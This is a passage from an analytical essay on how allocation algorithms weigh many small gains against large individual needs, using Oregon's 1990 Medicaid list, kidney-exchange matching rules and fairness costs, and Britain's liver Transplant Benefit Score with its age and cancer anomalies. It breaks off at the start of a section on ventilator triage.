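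Another of the paper's examples shows how dangerous it could be to ignore small probabilities. A driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Most buyers prefer the faster car, and a rule that gives such small probabilities zero weight would choose it too. Over a billion trips, about 1,000 people would die at the speed limit and about 500 at the lower speed.

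To protect people like Jones, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty $\alpha$ to the total if some identifiable group suffers an average harm that exceeds the population's average by more than $\beta$. The list of groups could include every set of up to five people. A large enough crowd can still outweigh any fixed penalty. If Jones loses 1,000 units, each viewer loses a hundredth of a unit and the penalty is 10,000, then the rule favors harming Jones once there are more than 1.1 million viewers. They suggest setting $\alpha$ higher than any total the population could reach. The rule then rejects any plan that puts five people just past the $\beta$ threshold if another plan keeps every listed group within it, however much that other plan harms everyone else.

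Another proposal is to replace the single default with a range, so that outcomes inside it count as neither harm nor benefit. A birthday present worth between $15 and $20, for example, neither harms nor benefits the child. That is sensible for presents, but it also means that losses inside the range are not counted. If a designer moves the range after each decision to fit people's new circumstances, fifty losses of 4 units can each fall inside it, and the system will report no harm.

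The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains why designers need to think about such repetition when individual decision-makers often do not. In her example, a rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But a designer who fixes the response to a hundred such choices can expect to save 150 people by always taking the gamble, compared with exactly 100 by always choosing the certain rescue. If the cases are independent, the chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 people is below 0.5%.

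Before automation, often nobody faced the choice for all hundred cases together, because each driver or doctor decided separately. Thoma doesn't think the designer's point of view should always take priority. If it does, machines will sometimes do things that a thoughtful person in the same situation could not permissibly do, but rejecting it means accepting results that are almost certainly worse overall.

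The case for the designer's view is stronger for small harms. A single torturer in Parfit's story could say that his own press made no noticeable difference, but a designer whose program makes all the presses could not. The designer also needs a record of what each person has lost over time, because the same total can be distributed differently. If the fifty decisions each fall on a different 250 people, then 12,500 people lose 4 units each. If they always fall on the same 250, those people lose 200 units each, and the total is still 50,000. Tomlin argues similarly that in health care one untreated minor ailment may be irrelevant next to a death, but a lifetime of them may not be, so limited aggregation should apply to a whole policy and not to each decision.

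### Oregon's list of 1990

Oregon tried to run a health programme on a sum. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more of its poor residents, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission had to rank the treatments, and in May 1990 it released a computer-generated list of about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. The computer ordered them by

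$$\frac{\text{cost of treatment}}{\text{gain in quality of life} \times \text{years the gain lasts}},$$

with the lowest figure at the top. Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and the weights came partly from a telephone survey of Oregonians.

The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. Capping a tooth ranked above removing an inflamed appendix, which can kill a patient who goes untreated:

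| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119 | 371 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 | 377 |

By the formula's estimates, an appendectomy does far more good than a tooth cap, adding 46.6 years of healthy life compared with 0.32. But for the price of one appendectomy the state could cap about 150 teeth, for a total of 48.2 years. On these figures the tooth caps come out narrowly ahead, as the 31 comfortable people do against option B.

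Hadorn blamed a conflict between cost-effectiveness and what ethicists call the rule of rescue, the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. He thought the public would not accept any ranking that ignored this duty. David Eddy, another physician, replied in the same journal later that year that the method had not been fairly tested. He pointed to inaccurate cost and benefit figures, and to categories so broad that they grouped together patients with very different needs.

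Eddy was right that the data were crude. The two treatments were only $4 apart, so a small correction could have reversed their order. But better data would not have removed the underlying problem, which is that the formula lets any minor treatment outrank a life-saving one if it is cheap enough. If an appendectomy actually cost half as much, it would rank well ahead of tooth capping, but tooth capping would move back in front if it then turned out to cost a third as much. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether 150 people's teeth can add up to one person's life.

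The commission abandoned the formula. For its next list, in 1991, it sorted treatments into seventeen categories and put those that prevent death and lead to full recovery at the top. Within each category it ranked treatments mainly by how much they benefit each patient, and the commissioners then moved items by hand where the order looked wrong. Appendectomy rose close to the top. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 items. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, partly because the survey had given low scores to life with a disability, and approved a revised version in 1993.

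The new method kept cheap, minor treatments from ranking above life-saving ones by largely ignoring cost. Ranking by benefit per patient puts an expensive treatment that greatly helps one person ahead of a cheap one that helps each of a hundred people almost as much, so if the money runs out after the first, the hundred get nothing.

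## Kidney exchange and the largest number of transplants

In a kidney exchange, each patient has a relative or friend willing to donate a kidney that the patient's body would reject. The exchange swaps donors between patients, and its software is usually designed to arrange as many transplants as possible. Counting patients loses much less information here than it did in Oregon, where the formula had to compare tooth caps with appendectomies, because the exchange offers only one treatment, a transplant from a living donor.

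### Cycles and chains

Blood type rules out many donors. A type O kidney suits any patient, type A suits A and AB patients, type B suits B and AB patients, and type AB suits only AB patients. Some patients also have antibodies against other people's tissue. Their CPRA score (calculated panel reactive antibody) estimates the percentage of donors whose tissue they would reject. Doctors usually call a patient with a score of 80 or more highly sensitised.

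In a two-way swap, each of two donors gives a kidney to the other's patient. In a three-way cycle, each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Surgeons normally operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out after his own patient had received a kidney, and another pair would have given up a kidney for nothing.

A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's partner then donates to another patient, and so on. Because each patient receives a kidney before their partner gives one, the operations can be months apart. In *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) names Matt Jones as the altruistic donor who started the first such chain, in 2007, and Ron Bunnell as its first "bridge donor", who later continued it.

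To find the best set of swaps, a program lists every allowed cycle and chain. Let $C$ be that list, let $n_c$ be the number of transplants in cycle or chain $c$, and let $x_c$ be 1 if the program selects $c$ and 0 if it does not. The program solves

$$\max \sum_{c \in C} n_c\,x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c\,:\,v \in c} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair or altruistic donor } v.$$

The constraint stops anyone from donating twice. This is a headcount rule that counts a person only if they get a transplant. To turn it into a weighted sum, the designer replaces $n_c$ with the total weight of the transplants in $c$. If cycles may include three pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. In practice, good solvers handle large cases by generating only the cycles they need.

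### One hard-to-match patient or two others

The following four pairs come from an example in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). Suppose also that patient 4 is highly sensitised.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Pair 1 can either swap with pair 4 or join a three-way cycle, in which donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3 and donor 3 to patient 1. The headcount rule selects the cycle because it produces three transplants and the swap produces two. If a transplant for patient 4 has weight $w$ and every other transplant has weight 1, the cycle scores 3 and the swap scores $1 + w$, so the swap is selected only if $w$ is above 2.

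Patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between patient 4 and patients 2 and 3, who all need the same thing. Taurek's critics would help the two. But an exchange runs its program repeatedly, and patients 2 and 3 may get another chance when patient 4 does not. Suppose patients 2 and 3 would each find a match later with probability $q$, and patient 4 with probability $r$, without displacing anyone else. The cycle then leads to an expected $3 + r$ transplants and the swap to $2 + 2q$, so the swap leads to more if $q > (1+r)/2$. If patient 4's chance is 10%, patients 2 and 3 each need a chance above 55%. When this condition is met, a rule that counts transplants over several years would favour patient 4 without giving anyone extra weight.

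That argument depends on good forecasts, and it may fail here because an O patient with an A donor and an A patient with an AB donor are both hard to place. It also leaves out how long each patient can survive the wait. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) shows that prioritising sensitised patients can conflict with prioritising patients who are running out of time, and finds an advantage in treating the urgent patients first.

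### The price of fairness

Computer scientists have measured how many transplants an exchange gives up when it favours hard-to-match patients. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, defined the price of fairness as

$$\text{POF} = \frac{u(M^*) - u(M_f)}{u(M^*)},$$

where $M^*$ is the set of swaps with the highest total value, $M_f$ is the set that a fairness rule picks, and $u$ is total value, for instance the number of transplants. In the four-pair example, the price of choosing patient 4 is one third.

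Their theoretical result concerns a strict rule that first matches as many highly sensitised patients as possible and only then maximises the total. In a very large pool without chains, and under certain assumptions about blood types and sensitisation, this rule almost surely reduces the number of transplants by no more than 2/33, or about 6%. With American blood types, the bound falls to about 1.5%. The loss is small because a large pool offers so many alternatives that the exchange can match nearly all sensitised patients without reducing the total. The exceptions are O patients with AB donors, like the patient in pair 4. Matching each of them reduces the total by one transplant, but such pairs are rare because only about 4% of Americans have type AB blood.

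Real pools were much smaller. Dickerson and colleagues applied the strict rule to 73 matching runs from the national exchange operated by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which used their code. The runs took place between October 2010 and August 2013. In about half of them, the rule did not reduce the number of patients matched. The average reduction was 4.1%, or 0.55 patients per run, but in the worst run it was a third.

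Those figures assume that every match leads to a transplant, but most fall through because of illness, further tests or other problems. When the researchers gave matches widely varying chances of success, the strict rule lost nearly all the expected benefit in some runs, because it required including sensitised patients even if their transplants were very unlikely to happen. Maximin has a similar fault, as its choice of option D for the sixteen people showed.

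A milder rule multiplies the value of a sensitised patient's transplant by $1 + \beta$. In the four-pair example, this rule favours patient 4 once $\beta$ exceeds 1. It also works better with fast solvers, because it only changes the numbers that go into them. The strict rule adds a condition on the whole set of swaps, which disrupts the shortcuts those solvers rely on.

Later theoretical work predicts that fairness rules lose a smaller share of transplants in large pools. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, showed that the theoretical loss stays small when the exchange also uses chains. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) proves that the loss tends to zero as the pool grows, and reports that it is typically below 1%. But the proof assumes that the average patient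 would reject fewer than 40% of donors on tissue grounds. About 60% of the patients in the UNOS exchange were highly sensitised, which alone puts the average at 48% or more. An exchange that matches only a few patients at a time should rely on its own records rather than a proof about very large pools.

The price of fairness also leaves out what the favoured patients gain. If a rule loses one transplant in ten, its price of fairness is the same whether it helps one sensitised patient or five. A committee needs to know both the loss and the gain to decide whether the sacrifice is worthwhile.

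### Weights from lay people

An exchange that always arranges as many transplants as possible often still has to choose between patients, because several sets of swaps may tie. A standard program breaks such ties arbitrarily, depending on details of the solver. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break them using ordinary people's moral judgments.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about patients a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty named age as something to consider, though the researchers had given it as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, and 44 named other aspects of health. The researchers turned these answers into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or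 no other major health problem.

Another 289 people then chose who should get a single kidney in all 28 possible pairings of the profiles, making 8,092 choices in total. To convert the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Freedman and colleagues obtained these results:

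| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one a month | no | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | one a month | yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | five a day | no | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | one a month | no | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | five a day | yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | one a month | yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | five a day | no | 23.6% | 0.011 |
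| 70 | five a day | yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The weights measure how reliably people prefer one profile to another, not how much more a transplant for that patient matters. Adding them up as ordinary weights would be absurd, because one patient with the top profile would outweigh 361 patients with the bottom one. Nobody in the survey had to choose between groups of different sizes, so the researchers used the weights only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$. It then solves the problem again, choosing the set with the highest total weight among those that include at least $Q$ patients. In the four-pair example, it always picks the three-way cycle.

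In 20 simulations of a five-year period, this program matched about 61.7% of pairs, the same as the standard program. The standard program matched every profile at about that rate, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Match rates rose for the three highest-ranked profiles and fell for the three lowest-ranked. Nearly all the change was among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, since most other pairs found a match under either program. Replacing the weights with almost equal ones that kept the same ranking changed the results very little.

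Some of these weights look like judgments about who deserves a kidney. Among both the young patients and the 70-year-olds, light drinkers with cancer in remission were chosen in more of their comparisons than heavy drinkers without it. The researchers had picked drinking as an example of behaviour that patients can perhaps control. A program with these weights could therefore deny someone a kidney because strangers disapprove of how that person used to live.

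Freedman and colleagues reply that they meant the study to demonstrate a method and do not recommend these weights for real patients. They say a working exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons, and should give whoever sets the weights expert advice on matters such as prognosis. They also limited the profiles to features that more people had called relevant than irrelevant, which excluded race.

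Expert advice would help, because the survey doesn't show how much participants' choices reflected blame and how much they reflected a guess that heavy drinkers would get fewer years from a kidney. The medical explanation seems incomplete, since the profiles described drinking before diagnosis, and the researchers note that drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. Using the weights only to break ties ensures that they never reduce the number of transplants in a run, but it does little for a 70-year-old former drinker whose chances fall well below everyone else's.

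### The priorities that exchanges use

The American national programme doesn't limit its weights to ties. It belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), and its software picks the set of exchanges with the most points. Under OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019), every match earns 100 points, plus extra points for features such as these:

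| Feature of the patient or pair | Extra points |
|---|---|
| CPRA of 80–84 | 125 |
| CPRA of 95 | 500 |
| CPRA of 100 | 2,000 |
| Patient has type O blood | 100 |
| Patient's own donor has type AB blood | 500 |
| Patient was under 18 at registration | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ while alive | 150 |
| Patient's donor has given a kidney, but the patient never received one | 1,000,000 |

Past donors also get points for their conduct, though few people would object to repaying someone who gave an organ. Waiting adds only 0.07 points a day, or about 26 a year. OPTN's *Policies* (2025) lists changes through November 2025, and none of them revises the points table. Other American exchanges set their own priorities.

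In the four-pair example, suppose patients 2 and 3 have CPRA scores below 20 and the patients differ only in CPRA. The three-way cycle then scores 1,175 points, while the swap scores 800 plus patient 4's CPRA points. Raising patient 4's CPRA from 94 to 95 lifts the swap's total from 1,100 to 1,300, so the American programme would choose the swap and perform two transplants instead of three.

Britain puts sensitisation much further down. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs four matching rounds a year, and NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out five criteria in strict order:

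1. Get as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting three-way exchanges that contain a two-way exchange.
2. Get as many transplants as possible.
3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Have as many two-way exchanges as possible inside the three-way ones.
5. Get the highest total match score.

The match score gives a patient 50 points for each earlier round, up to 50 for sensitisation, up to 15 for a good tissue match and 3 if the donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. It matters only if the first four criteria leave a tie, so patient 4's sensitisation could not make the three-way cycle lose. If pair 1 could also swap with pair 2 or pair 3 alone, the cycle would tie on the first criterion and win on the second. If tissue incompatibility ruled out both of those swaps, the first criterion would favour the swap with pair 4, however easy patient 4 was to match. The criteria are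 probably in this order because a smaller swap can still go ahead if part of a three-way exchange fails.

Hard-to-match patients in Britain get their main advantage before the matching round. NHSBT has offered altruistic donors' kidneys first to "Tier A" patients, who are especially hard to match or have waited a long time. Each of these donations produces one transplant, whereas a donation that starts a chain produces two or three. A 2024 change to the score for matching difficulty sent many more donors' kidneys to Tier A. According to NHSBT's *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients*, the number rose from 7 of 63 donors in 2023 to 26 of 65 in 2025, while the number of people who benefited from altruistic donors fell from 129 to 105.

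In 2025 the 39 other donors made 79 transplants possible, an average of about two each, counting donors who never started a chain. At that rate, giving a kidney to a Tier A patient is the better choice only if that transplant counts at least about twice as much as another. The required weight may be higher because most donors to Tier A had type O blood, which makes a kidney especially useful in an exchange. One reason to give Tier A patients more weight is that, between 2020 and 2025, the typical Tier A recipient was incompatible with 93% of donors and had waited five years, compared with 2% and about 15 months for the typical first recipient in a chain.

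NHSBT asked its kidney advisers in January 2026 whether to keep the priority, drop it or apply it only before some rounds. The policy in force since 10 April 2026 applies it only before the January and July rounds, when Tier A patients get the first offer. In April and October, altruistic donors go straight into the matching round. The advisers will review the arrangement in February 2027.

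## Britain's liver scheme and predicted benefit

Kidney exchanges can count transplants partly because most of their patients can survive on dialysis while they wait. Patients with failing livers have no equivalent treatment. Without a transplant, some will die within weeks and others could live for years. Since 20 March 2018, Britain has dealt with these differences by predicting how many days of life each patient would gain from a particular liver. NHSBT, which runs the scheme, calls this prediction the Transplant Benefit Score.

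### How the score ranks patients

NHSBT uses the score only for livers from donors who die while their hearts are still beating, after doctors have confirmed brain death. If a donor's heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre gets the first offer and its doctors choose the patient. For an adult donor of the first kind, the rules in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) work roughly like this:

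1. NHSBT offers the liver to higher-priority groups, such as people with sudden liver failure and people who also need a heart or lungs. If the liver is healthy enough to split, children and very small adults get the first offer of the smaller part.
2. If the liver, or the rest of it, is still available, a program picks one of two waiting lists at random. One time in ten it picks the list for less common conditions, called variant syndromes, and ranks those patients by waiting time. Otherwise it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the commonest liver cancer.
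3. On the main list, the program keeps patients with a compatible blood group who weigh within 20 kg of the donor.
4. For each of them it makes two predictions, survival with this liver and survival without a transplant. It draws on up to 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood-test results, and 6 about the donor.
5. It subtracts the second prediction from the first and ranks patients by the difference. If the top patient's centre declines, the offer moves down the list.

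The predictions come from survival curves, which plot a patient's chance of still being alive on each future day. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides from the launch, defines the score as the area between the two curves over five years, or 1,826 days:

$$B_i = \int_0^{1826} S_i^{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^{1826} S_i^{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

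Here $S_i(t)$ is patient $i$'s chance of being alive on day $t$. Each integral gives the number of days the patient can expect to live out of the next 1,826. The score can be negative if the liver on offer is so risky that the patient would probably do better to wait.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference between a person's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. This is nearly right but leaves out the timing of deaths. Suppose two patients each have a 90% chance of surviving all five years with a transplant and a 10% chance of dying during the operation. Without a transplant, the first will die after 100 days and the second after 1,500. Their chances of being alive in five years are the same, but the first patient scores 1,543 and the second 143.

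### Need, utility and benefit

NHSBT compared three goals before choosing benefit. It could give each liver to the patient who would die soonest without it (need), the patient who would live longest with it (utility), or the patient whose life it would extend the most (benefit). The case for need is that fewer people die waiting, and the case for utility is that each donated liver lasts longer. Benefit is a compromise between them, and the British Liver Trust notes that it is the hardest of the three to measure.

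Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's developers tested the options. They built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, using national records. They then took a separate group of patients, whose records had played no part in building the models, and simulated who would have received each liver under each rule. The launch slides give results for 2013, with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors:

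| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Patient-years are the total of everyone's expected survival, both on the waiting list and after a transplant. Utility did badly even on this measure. The patients who live longest after a transplant are often the ones who could have waited, so giving them the liver adds less life than their long survival suggests.

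Allocating by predicted benefit came first, with a gain of 681 patient-years over the existing scheme, but allocating by need alone gained 606. The two rules resulted in the same number of deaths. On these figures, predicting survival after the transplant added little to predicting survival without one.

According to the slides, the new scheme could save 45 more lives a year. That was probably optimistic, because the simulation allocated livers from both kinds of donor, while the real scheme applies the score only to livers from brain-dead donors. Allen and colleagues report that in the first two years NHSBT offered only 68% of those livers by score to adults and larger children on the non-urgent list.

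### The five-year limit

The developers stopped at five years because they did not have enough data on later outcomes. The limit in effect gives each of the first 1,826 days a weight of one and every later day a weight of zero. A liver that gives one patient forty more years therefore counts the same as one that gives another patient five.

Researchers measured the effect on different age groups with data from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. They had complete records for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to join the waiting list, and they combined these with representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, a British measure of liver disease based on blood tests. Yet the median score of the older group was almost twice as high:

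| Median prediction in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The third row is not exactly the first minus the second, because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups differ by only 26 days in survival with a transplant, but by 598 days in survival without one. Doctors list people only if they expect them to live at least five years after the operation, so five-year predictions hardly differ between patients. If survival with a transplant is almost the same for everybody, subtracting survival without one ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. NHSBT set out to maximise total life gained, but its scheme is closer to maximin, which favours the person with the worst prospects.

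An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very advanced disease. The comparable American and continental European scores did not favour either age group.

Only a much longer horizon could reverse the ranking. In an invented example, a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with a transplant and 0.7 without one, while a 35-year-old would live 25 more years with a transplant and 3 without.

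| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 4.3 | 2 |
| First 10 | 9.3 | 7 |
| First 15 | 11.3 | 12 |
| Whole lifetime | 11.3 | 22 |

Doubling the limit to ten years would not narrow the gap, because both patients would live through the extra five years if they got the liver. The younger patient ranks above the older one only once the limit passes about 14 years. Real survival is less certain, and the gap would narrow more gradually, but a modest extension might still help younger patients less than people expect.

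*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* provides some evidence about longer horizons by comparing the life expectancy of patients who had transplants with that of patients who did not. The difference was largest among moderately ill patients, at 6.62 years, and was 5.85 years among the sickest. Both figures exceed five years, the most that a five-year score can record. They are only a rough guide, since patients who get transplants may differ in other ways from those who don't.

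The age gap in the Edinburgh figures may also be partly an error. The models learned from patients on the old waiting list, where doctors usually gave livers to the sickest first. Nobody could observe how long the recipients would have lived without a transplant, so the models had to estimate this from people who were still waiting.

### Why cancer lowered the score

The score's predictions for cancer patients had a more obvious fault. In 2023, researchers including the liver specialist Ian Rowe reported that the model of survival without a transplant predicted longer lives for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller predicted benefit from one, so adding a tumour to a patient's record could lower the score. During roughly the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely received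 livers through the score.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to separate models for patients with and without cancer in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The launch slides show that the models of waiting-list survival used 660 registrations with cancer and 3,859 without it. People with cancer may join the list because of a tumour while their livers still work fairly well. Each model could therefore fit its own group of patients and still produce absurd results when the same patient was run through both. The fault was hard to spot from either model's coefficients because it appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through the two models.

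Raj and colleagues defended the score in a reply in *The Lancet*, which a reader cites in a comment below Narayanan and colleagues' article. They argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that an early transplant may do them little good if the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some cancer patients, but it does not explain why a tumour should lengthen anyone's predicted life without treatment.

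NHSBT recalculated the models on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023 it changed the models for patients without cancer so that being a hospital inpatient no longer affects their score. This discards a sign of serious illness, but it also stops a hospital's admission habits from affecting who gets a liver.

### The dispute over younger patients

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned the developers that the five-year limit would underestimate how much life younger patients gained. The group said that a younger patient's death usually means more lost years, that long waits could damage young people's careers and family lives, and that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives".

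Those are different arguments. The complaint about lost years is that the scheme is right to add up life gained but does so badly. The complaint about people who have not yet had a chance to live is that someone who has had 30 years of life is worse off than someone who has had 65, and so should get priority even if both stand to gain exactly ten years. A longer horizon would answer the first complaint but not the second.

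The limit became a public controversy in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had found out about the score by accident and learned that her doctors could neither override it nor appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

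Narayanan and colleagues give this as an example of a wider problem in predictive software, where designers predict something they have data on instead of what they care about. Here the designers wanted to know how much life a transplant would add, but they predicted only how much it would add within five years. NHSBT had published the list of facts that went into the score, but that list could not have revealed the bias, which came from what the score predicted. Narayanan and colleagues also argue that automation favours utilitarian rules because they are easier to calculate, and that a society should choose such a rule democratically. Trivedi said patients found the age bias especially unfair because young people are often born with liver disease, whereas older people more often develop it through drinking.

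NHSBT rejected the claim that people under 40 could not get a liver through the score. It said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received one that way over the previous three financial years, and that another 285 in that age group had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

Those figures show that Trivedi's statement was too strong, but not whether young patients were at a disadvantage. To find that out, NHSBT would need to compare their chances with those of equally ill older patients on the same list. About two thirds of these younger recipients got their livers by a route that did not use the score. On some of those routes, doctors choose the recipient and can help a patient with a low score.

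The best defence of the scheme is that it equalised the risk of dying on the waiting list across age groups, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. If two patients have equally bad blood tests but the older one will die much sooner, a score that ignores age will let more older people die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, requiring a certain age distribution among recipients, or removing age from the score. They are unenthusiastic about the last option, which is reasonable if the difference in survival is real.

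### Deaths and transplants since 2018

Allen and colleagues reported that, in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after joining the list than patients had before the scheme. Survival after transplant did not get worse.

Results over a longer period are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, follows adults on the non-urgent list for a year after they joined. It compares three years of registrations before the scheme with those after it, leaving out 2017/18, when patients' first year on the list ran into the new rules:

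| Year of joining (from 20 March) | Adults joining | Died or became too ill within a year | Transplanted within a year | Still on the list after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 959 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 925 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 924 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 986 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 978 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 825 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 1,038 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
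| 2022/23 | 1,016 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 927 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

In data that include the first half of 2024/25, 8.6% of patients who joined the waiting list under the new scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, down from 10.9%. At the old rate, there would have been about 148 more such cases over six and a half years, or 23 a year. That is about half the improvement predicted at the launch, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The two-year rate fell by less, from 12.9% to 11.1%, so the scheme may have delayed some deaths without preventing them.

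The share of patients still on the list after a year has risen from 17% before the scheme to 22% since. The score assigns no loss to an extra year of waiting if the patient survives it, however miserable the year. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, one person describes waiting over three years for a transplant at 39, and being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa.

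National sharing began on the same day as the score, so the score was not the only change. Before then, the local centre got the first offer and chose the patient. Patients in areas with few donors would probably have benefited from national sharing under any sensible ranking. The need rule also did well in the simulation, which suggests that a simpler score might have saved about as many lives.

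Because of the pandemic, NHSBT stopped offering livers by score from 27 March to 9 July 2020, and four centres temporarily closed to adult patients the following winter. The supply of livers also fell. Surgeons carried out 819 transplants from brain-dead donors in the year before the scheme, but an average of about 657 a year in the ninety months after it. The smaller supply helps explain the longer waits and makes the lower death rate more impressive than it looks. But the score changed in 2022 and 2023, so the later results come from a different formula from the one NHSBT launched.

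The review also found a statistically significant change in the ages of people who got livers from brain-dead donors (p = 0.00066). The p-value does not show how large the change was or which age groups gained. The median age of people joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so an ageing waiting list is unlikely to be the cause. The test cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of national sharing or of doctors' choices about which livers to accept. To isolate the score's effect, NHSBT would have had to introduce national sharing first, or use different rankings for different donors at the same time.

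### Plans for a needs-based score

In 2025 an NHSBT committee reviewed the whole scheme. The seven patient organisations asked the committee to reconsider how the score treats age, count more of the life gained after five years, include quality of life and publish the calculation in a form patients could follow.

The committee's draft report recommended moving to a score based on need. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, lists some details. The new score would include quality of life and other clinical factors alongside UKELD, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal, and people with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. It welcomed the plan, but wanted centres to keep choosing who gets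 livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair, because some of its members have depended on that discretion.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of the year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe had helped to expose both the cancer anomaly and the age gap. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that NHSBT has since changed its rules to give children much higher priority for adult donor hearts from December 2026. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still lists the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use for livers.

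In the 2013 simulation, ranking by need instead of benefit lost only 75 patient-years out of 5,262 and caused no extra deaths. But the simulation measured need with a full prediction of survival without a transplant, including the effect of age. UKELD uses only blood tests, which can look fairly good even when a tumour threatens someone's life, so the plan needs extra points for some diagnoses. Someone will have to decide how many points to give for a tumour, and how many for years of exhaustion or itching that are unlikely to kill the patient.

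## Emergency triage, lives and life-years

A patient who can no longer breathe needs a ventilator within hours, whereas liver patients can wait months for an organ offer. If a hospital has too few ventilators, its staff need a ranking they can work out at the bedside. American states and hospitals wrote such rankings for COVID-19 in early 2020, in documents called crisis standards of care. According to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, the first ethical frameworks for these plans focused on saving the most lives and the most life-years (years of life gained, summed over patients). A protocol that pursues both goals has to trade one off against the other.

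### Points for a ventilator

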